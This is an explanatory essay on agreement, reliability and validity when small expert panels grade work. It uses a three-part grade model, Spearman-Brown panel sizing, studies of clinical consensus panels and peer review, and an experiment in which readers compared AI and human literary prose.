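# Agreement and validity when a small panel of experts judges quality

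## What agreement among judges shows and what it leaves open

There is no answer key for an intelligence report, a treatment decision, an essay or an AI system's advice, so organisations ask a few experts to read the work and grade it. These grades rest on opinion, and the usual safeguard is to have several experts grade the same work and see whether they agree. Statisticians, psychologists and examining boards have studied this safeguard since the 1880s.

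Suppose an agency asks three experienced analysts to separately grade forty intelligence reports for quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. On most reports their grades match or differ by a point, and they mostly like the same reports best. The agency can conclude that it knows which reports are good only if the analysts would give much the same grades on rereading the reports next year, other qualified analysts would give them too, and the grades follow what the agency cares about, such as whether the reports' conclusions turned out to be true. Agreement among the three is fair evidence that their grades are repeatable, weaker evidence that other analysts would give similar grades, and hardly any evidence that reports with higher grades are more likely to be true.

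### Repeating a grade, replacing a judge, and being right

Repeatability is the easiest of these to test, and experienced judges do not always repeat their own judgments closely. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), collected marks that different examiners had given to the same examination papers. The typical gap between two examiners ran from 15 per cent of the average mark, in high-school geometry and history, to 28 per cent in English composition. A Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School then marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart, and her two sets of marks differed by 12 per cent. The samples are not the same, but much of the gap between two examiners seems to be one that a single examiner would show when marking the same papers twice.

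Sir Philip Hartog's inquiry into British examinations produced a harsher result. *Chance of Pass*, a 1935 United Press Association news cable, describes fourteen experienced examiners re-marking fifteen school-certificate scripts that had all received the same moderate mark from the examining authority. The examiners gave more than forty different marks. When they marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed the verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of the 210 cases (44 per cent). Scripts of more varied quality would presumably have produced fewer changes, since these were all middling.

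Whether other experts would give the same grades depends on who counts as another expert. Edgeworth defined the "true mark" of an exam script as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give it, which leaves open which population of examiners to use. In a talk, *Recognising the error of our ways*, Newton (2008) offers three candidates for the true value of a script: its average mark if the principal examiner marked it many times, its average over all the examiners trained by that principal examiner, or its average over many such groups, each with a different principal examiner. If the principal examiner has a pet dislike and passes it on in training, its effect on the marks is part of the true value when the population is that examiner's trainees, but an error when the population also includes examiners trained by others.

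When a question has a factual answer, a crowd's guesses can settle around a wrong one. Edgeworth asked people to guess his weight, and the average of 96 guesses matched the real figure, 10 stone 11 pounds. He also asked eighty people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. Their median answer was about 50, but the true figure is 6. When he split the answers into two batches of forty, the medians were 55 and 30. Edgeworth was only checking that guesses follow a roughly stable distribution, and he was satisfied that they did. But the guesses about the notes were stable around the wrong value, and asking more people of the same sort would not have brought the median to 6.

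A judge is a person who grades, an item is what the judge grades, and the target is what the grade should measure. The target is either the average view of a stated reference population or a later outcome. Agreement is how often, or how closely, judges give the same grade to the same item. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that would reappear with other judges of the same kind. Validity is how well the grades support the conclusion drawn from them. In the numerical examples below, validity is the correlation between grade and target, which is 1 when the two have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

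Judges can show high agreement and low reliability, or the reverse. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, illustrates both cases with made-up data. In the first data set, two judges give 80 people a 0 or a 1 and match on 96 per cent of them, but their grades correlate at only .39. Nearly all the matches are people who got a 0 from both judges. Four people got a 1 from at least one judge, and only one of them got a 1 from both. In the second data set, the judges grade 60 people on a scale from 0 to 4 and match exactly on only 47 per cent of them, but their grades correlate at .80 because the judges rank people in much the same order.

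Judges can rank items in the same order but give them different grades. One common reason is severity, a judge's constant tendency to grade high or low. Edgeworth called it the "personal equation", a term he borrowed from astronomers. On 400 English compositions with an average mark of 227, one examiner's marks were on average about 20 higher than the other's. Removing that constant difference reduced the typical gap between their marks only from 67 to 64, so severity explained very little of their disagreement. Edgeworth thought severity perhaps should not count at all, since a constant difference affects every candidate equally and does not change their order. That holds when the same judges grade every item. If judges divide the items among themselves, candidates graded by a harsh judge are unfairly disadvantaged.

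### A grade in three parts

Apart from the judge's severity, a grade reflects how far the item falls above or below that judge's own average, and this distance is the sum of three parts. The first part follows the target. The second is shared bias, a departure from the target that varies from item to item and that the judges on a panel have in common. For example, three analysts who trained in the same office may all give a higher grade to a report with long source notes, whether or not its conclusions are any good. The third is the judge's own error, which includes misreadings, passing moods and private tastes.

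Write T, S and E for the variances of these parts, that is, for how much each one varies across items. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add, and a single grade has variance T + S + E. Now average the grades of k judges. Their separate errors partly cancel, and the variance from that source drops to E/k. The target part and the shared bias are identical for every judge on the panel, so averaging leaves both exactly as they were. Two formulas follow:

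panel reliability = (T + S) / (T + S + E/k)

validity = √( T / (T + S + E/k) )

Shared bias (S) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the reliability formula. A replacement analyst from the same office would have the same fondness for source notes, so the bias counts as repeatable, and more of it raises reliability. In the validity formula, S appears only in the denominator. It makes the grades vary for a reason unrelated to the target, which lowers the correlation. Newton makes the same distinction when he describes assessment error as the inconsistency across replications plus *some* of the consistency.

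Treating T and S as uncorrelated doesn't restrict the model. If a taste for long source notes happens to favour accurate reports, the part of that taste that tracks accuracy can be counted in T and the rest in S. The model also assumes that judges err separately, which may be false. Judges who talk before grading, or who learn to apply a scale in the same way, can come to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes then belong in S rather than E. Stemler, following the measurement specialist John Linacre, warns that training judges to a forced consensus may threaten the validity of the scores for similar reasons.

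### Two panels of three

Suppose two hypothetical panels have three judges each. The judges on the mixed panel have different backgrounds and few leanings in common, and they disagree a good deal. Those on the like-minded panel share a background and an outlook. All six judges follow the target equally well, and the total variance of a single grade is 1 on both panels.

| | Mixed panel | Like-minded panel |
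|---|---|---|
| Target variance, T | .30 | .30 |
| Shared bias, S | .10 | .30 |
| Judge's own error, E | .60 | .40 |
| Correlation between two judges | .40 | .60 |
| Panel reliability | .67 | .82 |
| Validity | .71 | .64 |

For the mixed panel, the average grade has variance .30 + .10 + .60/3 = .60. Its reliability is .40/.60, or .67, and its validity is the square root of .30/.60, or .71. For the like-minded panel, the variance is .30 + .30 + .40/3 = .73. These judges agree more, with a reliability of .60/.73, or .82, but their average grade is a less accurate measure of quality, with a validity of .64.

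A single judge from either panel has the same validity, .55. So the difference comes entirely from averaging. Most of what is wrong with a mixed judge's grade is private to that judge, and it shrinks when the panel pools its grades; nearly half of what is wrong with a like-minded judge's grade is common property and does not shrink at all. Adding like-minded judges without limit would lift that panel's validity only to .71, which the three mixed judges have already reached. (How reliability itself grows with the number of judges is a matter for the section on panel size.)

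Experts may agree because they share knowledge, so like-mindedness is not a fault in itself. A panel with T = .50, S = .10 and E = .40 has the same reliability as the like-minded panel, .82, and its validity is .83. The two panels would also show the same correlations between judges and the same spread of grades. A panel's grades can be used to estimate T + S and E, but not to separate T from S. To separate them, the agency needs information from outside the panel, either from different experts or from outcomes.

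The same doubt arises with actual panels. In *Assessing Reliability of Expert Ratings Among Judges Responding to a Survey Instrument*, Litzinger (2006) had judges rate the learning outcomes in an American accreditation standard for engineering degrees, and compared a diverse group with groups from industry alone and from education alone. Coefficients of agreement and consistency were high throughout, from .79 to .91, and agreement rose when the judges had a common background. Either shared knowledge or a shared outlook could explain the rise. Litzinger also notes that judges sometimes disagree because they hold different opinions, and that this disagreement may be worth knowing about.

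Shared bias can also come from outside the judges. Robert Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) reworks figures from a science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Students did tasks such as classifying leaves, identifying a rock and finding out why fish were dying in a lake at five stations, and three raters scored every response from 0 to 4. Lasting differences between students accounted for a variance of .298. Differences in which tasks each student did well on accounted for .493, and leftover variation for .148. The raters' own leanings contributed almost nothing.

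If a school measured science ability with just one of those tasks and three raters, all three would see the same lucky or unlucky performance, so the .493 would serve as S. The formulas then give a panel reliability of .94 but a correlation of only about .60 with the student's ability across tasks. More tasks would help, whereas more raters would make little difference. Brennan estimates a coefficient of .82 for ten tasks with one rater, compared with .73 for five tasks with three raters. This coefficient resembles reliability but counts the luck of the task as error. Brennan notes that people once assumed a test with high reliability between raters had no other serious reliability problem. Most investigators now treat high reliability between raters as necessary but not sufficient.

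### The limit that reliability sets on validity

The two formulas have a simple relation:

validity = √( T / (T + S) ) × √( panel reliability )

Validity can never exceed the square root of reliability, because the fraction T/(T + S) cannot be more than 1. A panel with a reliability of .49 cannot correlate above .70 with its target, however well chosen its members are. The like-minded panel has a higher ceiling on validity than the mixed panel (.90 versus .82), but its actual validity is lower (.64 versus .71). Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient, a textbook rule that *Correcting fallacies about validity as the most fundamental concept* (Bademci, 2022) repeats.

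The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula behind this limit in 1904, in the form of a correction. Random error in two measures weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between them, and one can estimate how strong the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √( reliability of one measure × reliability of the other )

If a panel's grades have a reliability of .82 and correlate at .40 with a later measure of success whose own reliability is .50, the corrected correlation is .40/√(.82 × .50), or about .62. So the true relation may be fairly strong even when the observed correlation is modest, and noise in the outcome measure can lower that correlation as much as noise in the panel's grades. But the correction removes only E. For the like-minded panel and a perfectly measured target, it raises validity from .64 to .71, still well short of 1,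 because the shared bias remains.

Edgeworth's work on examinations may be the earliest discussion of how measurement error affects test scores, according to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*. Spearman came to the problem while studying whether one general ability lies behind all tests of intelligence, because differences in reliability between the tests were distorting his correlations. The statistician Karl Pearson objected, correctly, that Spearman's correction for this could give impossible values above 1. For example, it turns an observed correlation of .70 with reliabilities of .80 and .50 into 1.11, which in practice means that at least one of the three estimates is off. Their feud lasted nearly 25 years. In 1910 Spearman and William Brown published, back to back, a formula for how reliability changes with the length of a test, and in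 1927 other researchers showed that it also predicts the effect of adding raters. Lee Cronbach gave the field its most familiar reliability coefficient, alpha. In a 1972 book, he and three colleagues set out generalizability theory, the method Brennan uses, which splits the single error term of the older theory into separate sources such as judges and tasks.

### Moss's question

In her 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", the education researcher Pamela Moss questioned the textbook rule that scores must be reliable to be valid. In standard practice, judges score pieces of work independently, and their scores must be consistent to be taken seriously. Moss contrasted this with an approach from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, in which readers who know the context consider all the evidence about a person together, challenge one another's readings, and argue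 their way to a conclusion. A committee hiring a professor works roughly like this. Its members may disagree widely at first, but few people would call the appointment invalid for that reason.

*An integrative approach to portfolio evaluation for teacher licensure* (1998) describes judges trying out such a procedure for the first time, on portfolios that could help American states decide whom to license as teachers. The judges discussed several sources of evidence together and wrote a joint conclusion. The article presents hermeneutics as a complement to psychometrics, the statistical theory of tests, rather than a replacement for it. Part of the case for the approach is that acceptable reliability among readers is harder to get when they see richer evidence, which Schutz and Moss (2004) describe as a central dilemma in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*. An organisation that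 insists on high reliability can always get it by having judges look at less or count something simple. In the model's terms, this lowers E but may well lower T too.

Robert Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means a particular index, such as the correlation between raters, there can be validity without it, because such indices suit some problems and not others. If it means the credibility of the evidence for the inference at hand, there cannot. Someone who uncritically accepts weak or misleading observations may still reach a correct conclusion, but only by coincidence, and Mislevy declines to call that valid. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, likewise attributes some of the controversy to inconsistent definitions of reliability and proposes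 settling on one. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, see a disagreement about values as well as words. They accept both standardised testing and judgment in context, but want judgment in context to have a larger role than it has had.

Mislevy's distinction seems right, and the three-part model shows why. Moss's point holds for correlations between individual judges. The mixed panel is better than the like-minded panel, even though its judges correlate less (.40 against .60), and a committee that reaches its verdict by argument may have no individual scores to correlate. But the attenuation limit still applies to the committee's verdict. If a second committee, equally well informed, read the same files and the first committee's verdicts did not help predict the second's, then the outcome would depend on who sat on the committee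 and not on the candidate, so it could not be a valid judgment of the candidate. If the two committees did reach the same verdicts, it would still matter where their members came from, because two committees from one department may share a bias, just as three analysts from one office may.

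## Deciding whose judgment counts and choosing the judges

Before an organisation chooses judges, it has to decide whose idea of quality the grades should represent. The agency with forty intelligence reports might want to know whether they meet the standard its chief analyst has set. It might want the average view of the analytic profession, or the view of the officials who read and act on the reports. Or it might want to know which reports will turn out to be right.

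These targets require different judges. If the target is the chief analyst's standard, one deputy who has thoroughly absorbed it can apply it, and someone who thinks the standard is wrong doesn't belong on the panel. (The reference population here is a single person, much like the principal examiner in Newton's first definition of a script's true value.) If the target is the profession's view, the panel needs analysts from many offices. If it is the officials' view, the panel needs officials, and if they have no patience with source notes, the agency has to accept that even if every analyst disagrees. If the target is a later outcome, the best judges are the people whose grades predict it, and job titles are at most a hint about who they are.

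It is easy to recruit judges who represent one group's opinion and then report the results as if they measured something else. Three senior analysts from one office can tell the agency what that office thinks of a report, but the summary that reaches the director will probably present their opinion as a measure of the report's quality.

### From a grade to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a way to lay such claims out when he proposed, in 1992, treating validity as an argument. On his account, people do not validate a test as such. They validate a conclusion that someone wants to draw from its scores, by stating each inference between the performance and the conclusion and then checking the doubtful ones. For graded work the chain usually has four inferences:

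1. Scoring, from the performance to the grade: the judges read the report properly and applied the criteria.
2. Generalisation, from this panel's grade to the average grade that all such judges would give.
3. Extrapolation, from that average grade to the wider quality, such as the soundness of the report's conclusions.
4. Decision, from the quality to an action, such as sending the report to a minister.

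Evidence for one inference cannot replace evidence for another. High agreement supports generalisation, provided the judges are a fair sample of the people they stand for, but it does not support extrapolation.

The choice of judges matters most to generalisation, because a panel may not represent its population. Generalisation also covers other tasks and occasions, as with Brennan's science stations, and the choice of judges doesn't help with those. The choice also matters to extrapolation, because an entire profession can share a mistaken idea of what makes a report good. The agency's target determines how much of the chain it has to defend. It needs extrapolation if it wants accurate reports, but can go straight from generalisation to its decision if it wants only the profession's average view.

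The model of a grade in three parts can separate these two inferences. Divide the shared bias S into S₁, which only the panel's own members have in common, and S₂, which the whole reference population has in common. Then

generalisation = √( (T + S₂) / (T + S₁ + S₂ + E/k) )

extrapolation = √( T / (T + S₂) )

Generalisation here is the correlation between the panel's average grade and the population's average view, and extrapolation is the correlation between the population's view and the outcome. Their product is the earlier formula for validity.

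The like-minded panel from the previous section might owe .20 of its shared bias to a habit of the judges' own office and .10 to a habit of the whole profession. Its grades would then correlate at .74 with the profession's average view and at .64 with the outcome, so the panel's validity depends on which of these is the target. If the agency recruits the three analysts from three different offices, each office habit becomes one judge's own error, and averaging shrinks it. The like-minded panel then becomes the mixed panel, and the two correlations rise to .82 and .71. Recruiting more widely within the profession cannot remove the remaining .10, because every analyst has it.

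### Two groups of readers, opposite verdicts

In an experiment on literary prose, the result reversed depending on who judged. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words that AI models and human writers produced in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The human writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers, recruited online through Prolific, made 10,920 judgments in total.

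In one condition, which the study calls in-context prompting, the models received the same instructions as the writers, plus some examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. The three prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about readers than about how well AI writes now.

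| | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | .41 | 1.82 | 57% | .08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | .58 | 1.06 | 51% | .10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | .67 | 5.42 | 70% | .12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | .54 | 16.65 | 80% | .26 |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the human text and one above 1 favours the AI text. Kappa is agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The odds ratios make the readers look more lopsided than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and when there are only two options this squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to trained readers choosing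 the AI excerpt in about 27 per cent of pairs, not 12 per cent. (The percentages for the prompted models come from this conversion, and those for the fine-tuned model are the study's own predictions.)

With prompted models, the trained readers clearly thought the human prose better, and the general readers somewhat preferred the AI prose. The trained readers' much higher agreement with one another is not by itself a reason to side with them. A kappa of .08 among general readers means that one reader's choice barely helps predict another's from the same pair, but their average preference can still be estimated precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their odds ratio on quality is 1.53 to 2.15, proportionally much narrower than the trained readers' interval of 0.06 to 0.28, because there were so many more general readers. If the aim is to find out what general readers prefer on average,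 their disagreement is part of what is being measured, and the way to deal with it is to ask many of them. Some of the disagreement may come from careless clicking, but random clicks would pull the result towards an even split, making any preference look weaker than it is.

The trained readers may have agreed because they notice things in prose that other readers miss, or because they had studied in similar programmes and shared an idea of good prose. They also wrote the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but shared taste could lead them both to write prose with certain qualities and to reward those qualities in a colleague's excerpt.

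The more confidently Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classed a prompted excerpt as machine-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers. Stylistic features, above all the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4 per cent of the effect among trained readers. For a literary magazine, a dislike of cliché is part of judging quality, so it belongs in T. For a publisher who wants to know what customers will enjoy, it belongs in S if customers don't share it.

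Fine-tuning removed most of the conflict. Pangram classed 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and both groups of readers now preferred the AI text on both questions, general readers by a wider margin. The trained readers' kappa rose from .41 to .67 on quality and fell slightly from .58 to .54 on style. They agreed most on quality when their overall preference was weakest, with the AI text chosen in 58 per cent of pairs. This is possible because readers can agree on which pairs favour the AI text while having almost any overall preference.

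A sponsor with two plausible reference populations should find out whether their judgments differ before arguing about which population is right. In the results from Chakrabarty and colleagues, the choice of population affects only the size of the preference after fine-tuning, but with the prompted models it determines which writing is preferred. In that case, the sponsor has to choose the population according to the purpose of the grading. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results as evidence on American copyright law, under which one test of fair use is the effect on the market for the original work. Buyers' preferences bear most directly on that market. General readers resemble buyers more closely than MFA graduates do, although people who answer surveys on Prolific don't necessarily buy literary novels.

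### What a judge's profession does to the grades

Medical researchers have studied panel composition at length, because panels of clinicians often rate how appropriate a treatment is for a certain kind of patient, and health services turn the ratings into guidelines. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, collected 22 studies that compared different kinds of participant within panels and 30 that compared the results of two or more panels. The clearest finding is that practitioners who perform a procedure rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. Similarly, people subject to performance criteria judge them more critically than others do. Country made no consistent difference, and apart from specialty, they found little general evidence that judges' characteristics matter.

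This finding does not show who is right. Surgeons may favour an operation because they have seen it work, because they earn their living by it, or because they mainly see patients whom other doctors have already judged suitable. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels from several specialties to panels from one because mixed panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason if the target is the view of medicine as a whole, but if the target is patients' recovery, the range of opinions helps only indirectly. We would also want to know whether patients do better under the mixed panels' advice.

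Many of the earlier studies were also statistically weak because they treated each rating as an independent observation. Each panellist rates dozens of scenarios, and one person's ratings tend to go up or down together, so this makes the results look more precise than they are. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, avoided the problem with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between groups. Their sample was also unusually large, with 346 English clinicians in 20 groups.

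The clinicians rated four treatments (cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants) for patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. They rated 64 scenarios, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Half of the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Sixteen groups rated the scenarios privately by post, met to discuss them, and then privately rated them again. The other four worked entirely by post.

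Profession made the largest difference. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs' first ratings were an estimated 1.2 points lower than those of mental health professionals for cognitive behavioural therapy and 0.6 points lower for behavioural therapy, but about 0.3 points higher for psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants. After the model allowed for profession and the other factors, participants' general leanings for or against treatment had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A GP and a psychiatrist could therefore differ more over cognitive behavioural therapy because of their professions than two members of the same profession typically would because of their general leanings.

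Age and sex mattered less than specialty. Older panellists were more doubtful about treating chronic fatigue syndrome than irritable bowel syndrome, which seems to reflect doubts about whether chronic fatigue syndrome is a real condition. Women, but not men, rated the treatments more favourably when asked to assume ideal resources. Carpenter and colleagues tested 18 such interactions in each model without correcting for the number of tests, and they expect age and sex to affect a panel's results only slightly. An organisation choosing nine judges should therefore give balancing specialties priority over balancing ages.

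Whether a group was mixed or made up only of GPs had no significant overall effect on its median ratings. Carpenter and colleagues take this to mean that GPs in mixed groups rated much as GPs did among themselves. But the overall effect is an average across all the scenarios, and the professions differed in opposite directions on different treatments. Mental health professionals would raise a panel's ratings for cognitive behavioural therapy and lower them for antidepressants, and these shifts would partly cancel in the average. A guideline on one treatment could therefore still depend on which professions were on the panel.

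The discussions did not remove the professional differences. In the second round, participants moved about 0.3 points towards their group's median for every point they had started away from it. Among participants who had started equally far from the median, mental health professionals shifted 0.12 points further in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. Together, these estimates imply that the gap on that treatment shrank only from 1.2 points to about 1.0. According to Carpenter and colleagues, most earlier studies found that the gap between clinicians who provide a treatment and those who do not stayed about the same or shrank between rounds. They count among these studies a 1995 comparison of a single-discipline and a multi-discipline panel by Coulter, Adams and Shekelle. But in a 1991 study of gallbladder surgery, the ratings of a mixed panel and a panel of surgeons moved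 apart.

### Judges from the same field and judges from outside it

Jirschitzka, Oeberst and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that specialists in a field agree more about work in it than outsiders do. In *Inter-rater reliability and validity of peer reviews in an interdisciplinary field*, they analysed 443 reviews, written by 130 reviewers, of 145 papers at an interdisciplinary conference. They sorted both papers and reviewers into experimental psychology, empirical social research and information technology, then compared reviewers who shared a paper's discipline with reviewers who did not.

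Single-judge reliability, the reliability of one reviewer's grades, was poor on every scale. For the overall evaluation, it was .23 among reviewers from the paper's own discipline and .18 among reviewers from outside it. On the four specific scales, it was higher among the outside reviewers: .37 versus .13 for relevance, .35 versus .20 for novelty, .46 versus .14 for significance, and .39 versus .13 for soundness. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two groups did not differ significantly in severity.

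This is weak evidence that discipline makes no difference. The average paper had only one or two reviewers from its own discipline, and a paper with one such reviewer provides no direct information about how well two reviewers from that discipline would agree. The 95 per cent interval for the difference on significance runs from zero or below to .67, so the effect could be anything from none to very large. The reviewers also chose which papers to review. Someone who volunteers for a paper outside their field is probably interested in its subject, and may know more about it than a randomly chosen outsider.

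Even a firm result about reliability would not tell the organisers which reviewers to trust. Accepted papers with higher relevance ratings from reviewers in their own discipline later gathered more citations, although these relevance ratings were among the least reliable in the study, at .13. Accepted papers that the same reviewers rated higher for novelty gathered fewer citations. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and accepted papers are a restricted sample, but dropping the relevance ratings because the reviewers agreed so little would have been a mistake.

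When judges see different sides of an item, asking whether they are interchangeable may be the wrong test. In *Parent-Professional Congruence*, Suen, Logan and colleagues (1995) recommend instead examining the reliability of the pooled information from parents and professionals who assess young children. Earlier researchers had taken differences between the two groups' ratings of the same child as a sign that parents' ratings are untrustworthy. But some disagreement is to be expected, because a parent sees the child at breakfast and a psychologist sees the child in a clinic, so each knows something the other does not.

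Pooling tends to help even when the outsider is the weaker judge. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) reports that a simple equation predicts very accurately how valid the average of several judges will be. For two judges whose grades have the same spread, the standard formula is

validity of the average = (v₁ + v₂) / √(2 + 2r)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two judges' own correlations with the target and r is the correlation between their grades. Suppose a GP's ratings correlate at .55 with patients' recovery. If the second judge is another GP who is equally good and correlates at .60 with the first, their average has a validity of .61. If it is instead a psychiatrist whose ratings correlate at only .50 with recovery and at .30 with the GP's, the average has a validity of .65. The psychiatrist could be as weak as .45 and the mixed pair would still come out slightly ahead.

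A judge who disagrees with the others is useful only if that judge independently tracks the target. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would also correlate weakly with the experts, and at .40 the psychiatrist would make the pair worse than two GPs. The formula also assumes that both judges are trying to measure the same target. If the sponsor wants the GPs' view of a treatment, a psychiatrist's rating measures something else, however well it predicts recovery.

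### Ways of recruiting and the claims they support

Random sampling gives the clearest basis for generalising from a panel to a population. The sponsor defines the reference population, obtains a list of its members and draws names at random. For many kinds of expertise no list exists, so the sponsor has to build one from nominations. The panel then represents the people on that list, and represents the profession only to the extent that the nominators looked beyond their friends. An easy safeguard is to seek nominations from several bodies that do not usually agree, such as two rival institutes and a professional association. Another is to draw the nominees to invite at random instead of letting the organiser choose them.

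People on the list can refuse to take part. Carpenter and colleagues drew names at random from national lists of GPs and mental health professionals, but only 6.8 per cent of those they invited took part in the groups that met, and 8.8 per cent in the postal ones. The GPs who took part were typical of English GPs in age and sex, but they may have differed in other ways. If participants would on average rate a treatment half a point higher than refusers, then with 6.8 per cent taking part, the panel's average would be 0.932 × 0.5, or 0.47, points higher than the average for everyone invited. Random invitations do little good if nearly everyone declines, unless the sponsor can show that refusers think much as participants do. The sponsor could check this by paying a few refusers to grade a handful of items.

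A small random panel can also miss a school of thought. If 30 per cent of a profession belongs to a minority school, a random panel of three will include nobody from it about one time in three (.7³ = .34). With nine judges the risk falls to 4 per cent. Stratified sampling avoids this risk by dividing the list into groups, such as specialties, and drawing a fixed number of judges from each. The sponsor can then report what each group thinks and combine their judgments in whatever proportion the target requires.

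The sponsor chooses that proportion, deliberately or not, and the effect can be large. The lists in the English study held 27,723 GPs and only 720 mental health professionals, but the mixed groups that met had roughly equal numbers of each. The two professions differed by 1.2 points on cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome. Giving each profession half the weight puts the average 0.6 points above the GPs' view, while counting every clinician on the lists equally puts it only 0.03 points above. Neither weighting is neutral, and the choice depends on whether the panel is meant to weigh two kinds of expertise, which suits equal seats, or to report what clinicians think, which suits seats in proportion to each profession's numbers.

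Many panels are made up of people chosen for their recognised expertise, a method Carpenter and colleagues contrast with their own random sample of ordinary practitioners. Choosing recognised experts can be right if the panel is meant to predict an outcome and its members have a record of predicting it. It is a poor way to find out what a profession thinks, because eminent people may have unusual views, and some became eminent by promoting those views.

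Convenience samples, made up of colleagues, volunteers or graduates of a familiar programme, are common and often unavoidable. They support claims about the people who took part, but any wider claim needs a separate argument that those people resemble the rest. Chakrabarty and colleagues give such an argument for their MFA readers, noting that 17 of the 20 young writers whom *The New Yorker* singled out in 2010 had the degree. This shows that many acclaimed writers hold an MFA, but the study needs evidence that people with an MFA judge prose as other accomplished writers, editors and critics do. A better test would give the same pairs to a dozen editors without the degree.

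Some organisers try out a pool of candidates and keep the ones who agree. This rule favours the like-minded panel over the mixed one, although the like-minded panel's grades follow the target less closely. It also selects panels partly by luck. Ten candidates can form 120 different panels of three, and the panel that agrees most on a trial set of items will usually agree less on the next set. In *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, Linacre warns against forced consensus, a warning Stemler takes up. Linacre would investigate a rating that contradicts the others but would not reject it automatically.

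The case for removing discordant ratings rests on an assumption that sponsors should check. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) assumes that a true rating exists and that raters miss it because of fatigue, bad handwriting or a misunderstanding of the scoring guidelines. This is surely right for a spelling test, where a judge who disagrees with the rest has probably made a slip. But a judge who disagrees about a treatment decision or a short story may be the only panel member from a large part of the reference population.

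An organiser who suspects a candidate of carelessness can test for it directly. The candidate can grade the same twenty items twice, some weeks apart, as Mrs Bryant did with her geometry papers, or grade a few items that contain a plain factual error. A candidate who fails these tests is unreliable, whatever one's view of quality. If the candidates who pass still disagree, the organiser should keep them and report the disagreement, because agreement among judges selected for agreeing is not evidence that other experts would give the same grades.

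## Deciding how many judges are needed

Once an organisation has decided whose judgment it wants, it can work out how many judges to hire. The number depends on how noisy one judge's grades are compared with the real differences between the items, and on how the organisation will use the grades. In the examples below, two examiners are enough for one set of essays, but a panel rating drawings for creativity needs twelve members.

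### The Spearman-Brown formula

In the three-part model, averaging the grades of k judges leaves T + S unchanged and cuts E to E/k. If a single grade has a total variance of 1 and single-judge reliability is r, then T + S = r and E = 1 − r. Panel reliability, R, is therefore

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the formula that Spearman and Brown published in 1910. To turn it round, take the ratio of repeatable variance to error variance, which is r/(1 − r) for one judge. Averaging k grades divides the error variance by k, so it multiplies this ratio by k. The panel's ratio, R/(1 − R), is then k × r/(1 − r), and the number of judges that gives a chosen reliability is

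k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

rounded up to a whole number.

| Single-judge reliability | Judges for .70 | Judges for .80 | Judges for .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| .20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| .30 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| .40 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| .60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Raising a panel's reliability from .80 to .90 takes 2.25 times as many judges, whatever the reliability of a single judge (r), because the ratio of reliability to unreliability rises from 4 (.80/.20) to 9 (.90/.10).

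How reliable a panel needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose two panels of the same kind each grade a large batch of reports and pick the better half. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, the second panel will choose about 63 per cent of the first panel's picks when panel reliability is .40, 80 per cent when it is .80 and 86 per cent when it is .90, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A reliability of .60 may be enough for deciding which reports deserve a second look, but if the grades determine who is dismissed, even .90 leaves a good many people on the wrong side of the line by chance.

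The formula assumes that each added judge is as good as the others and makes errors independently, so it overestimates the benefit of adding judges when they confer before grading.

### Fifteen judges and sixty-four reports

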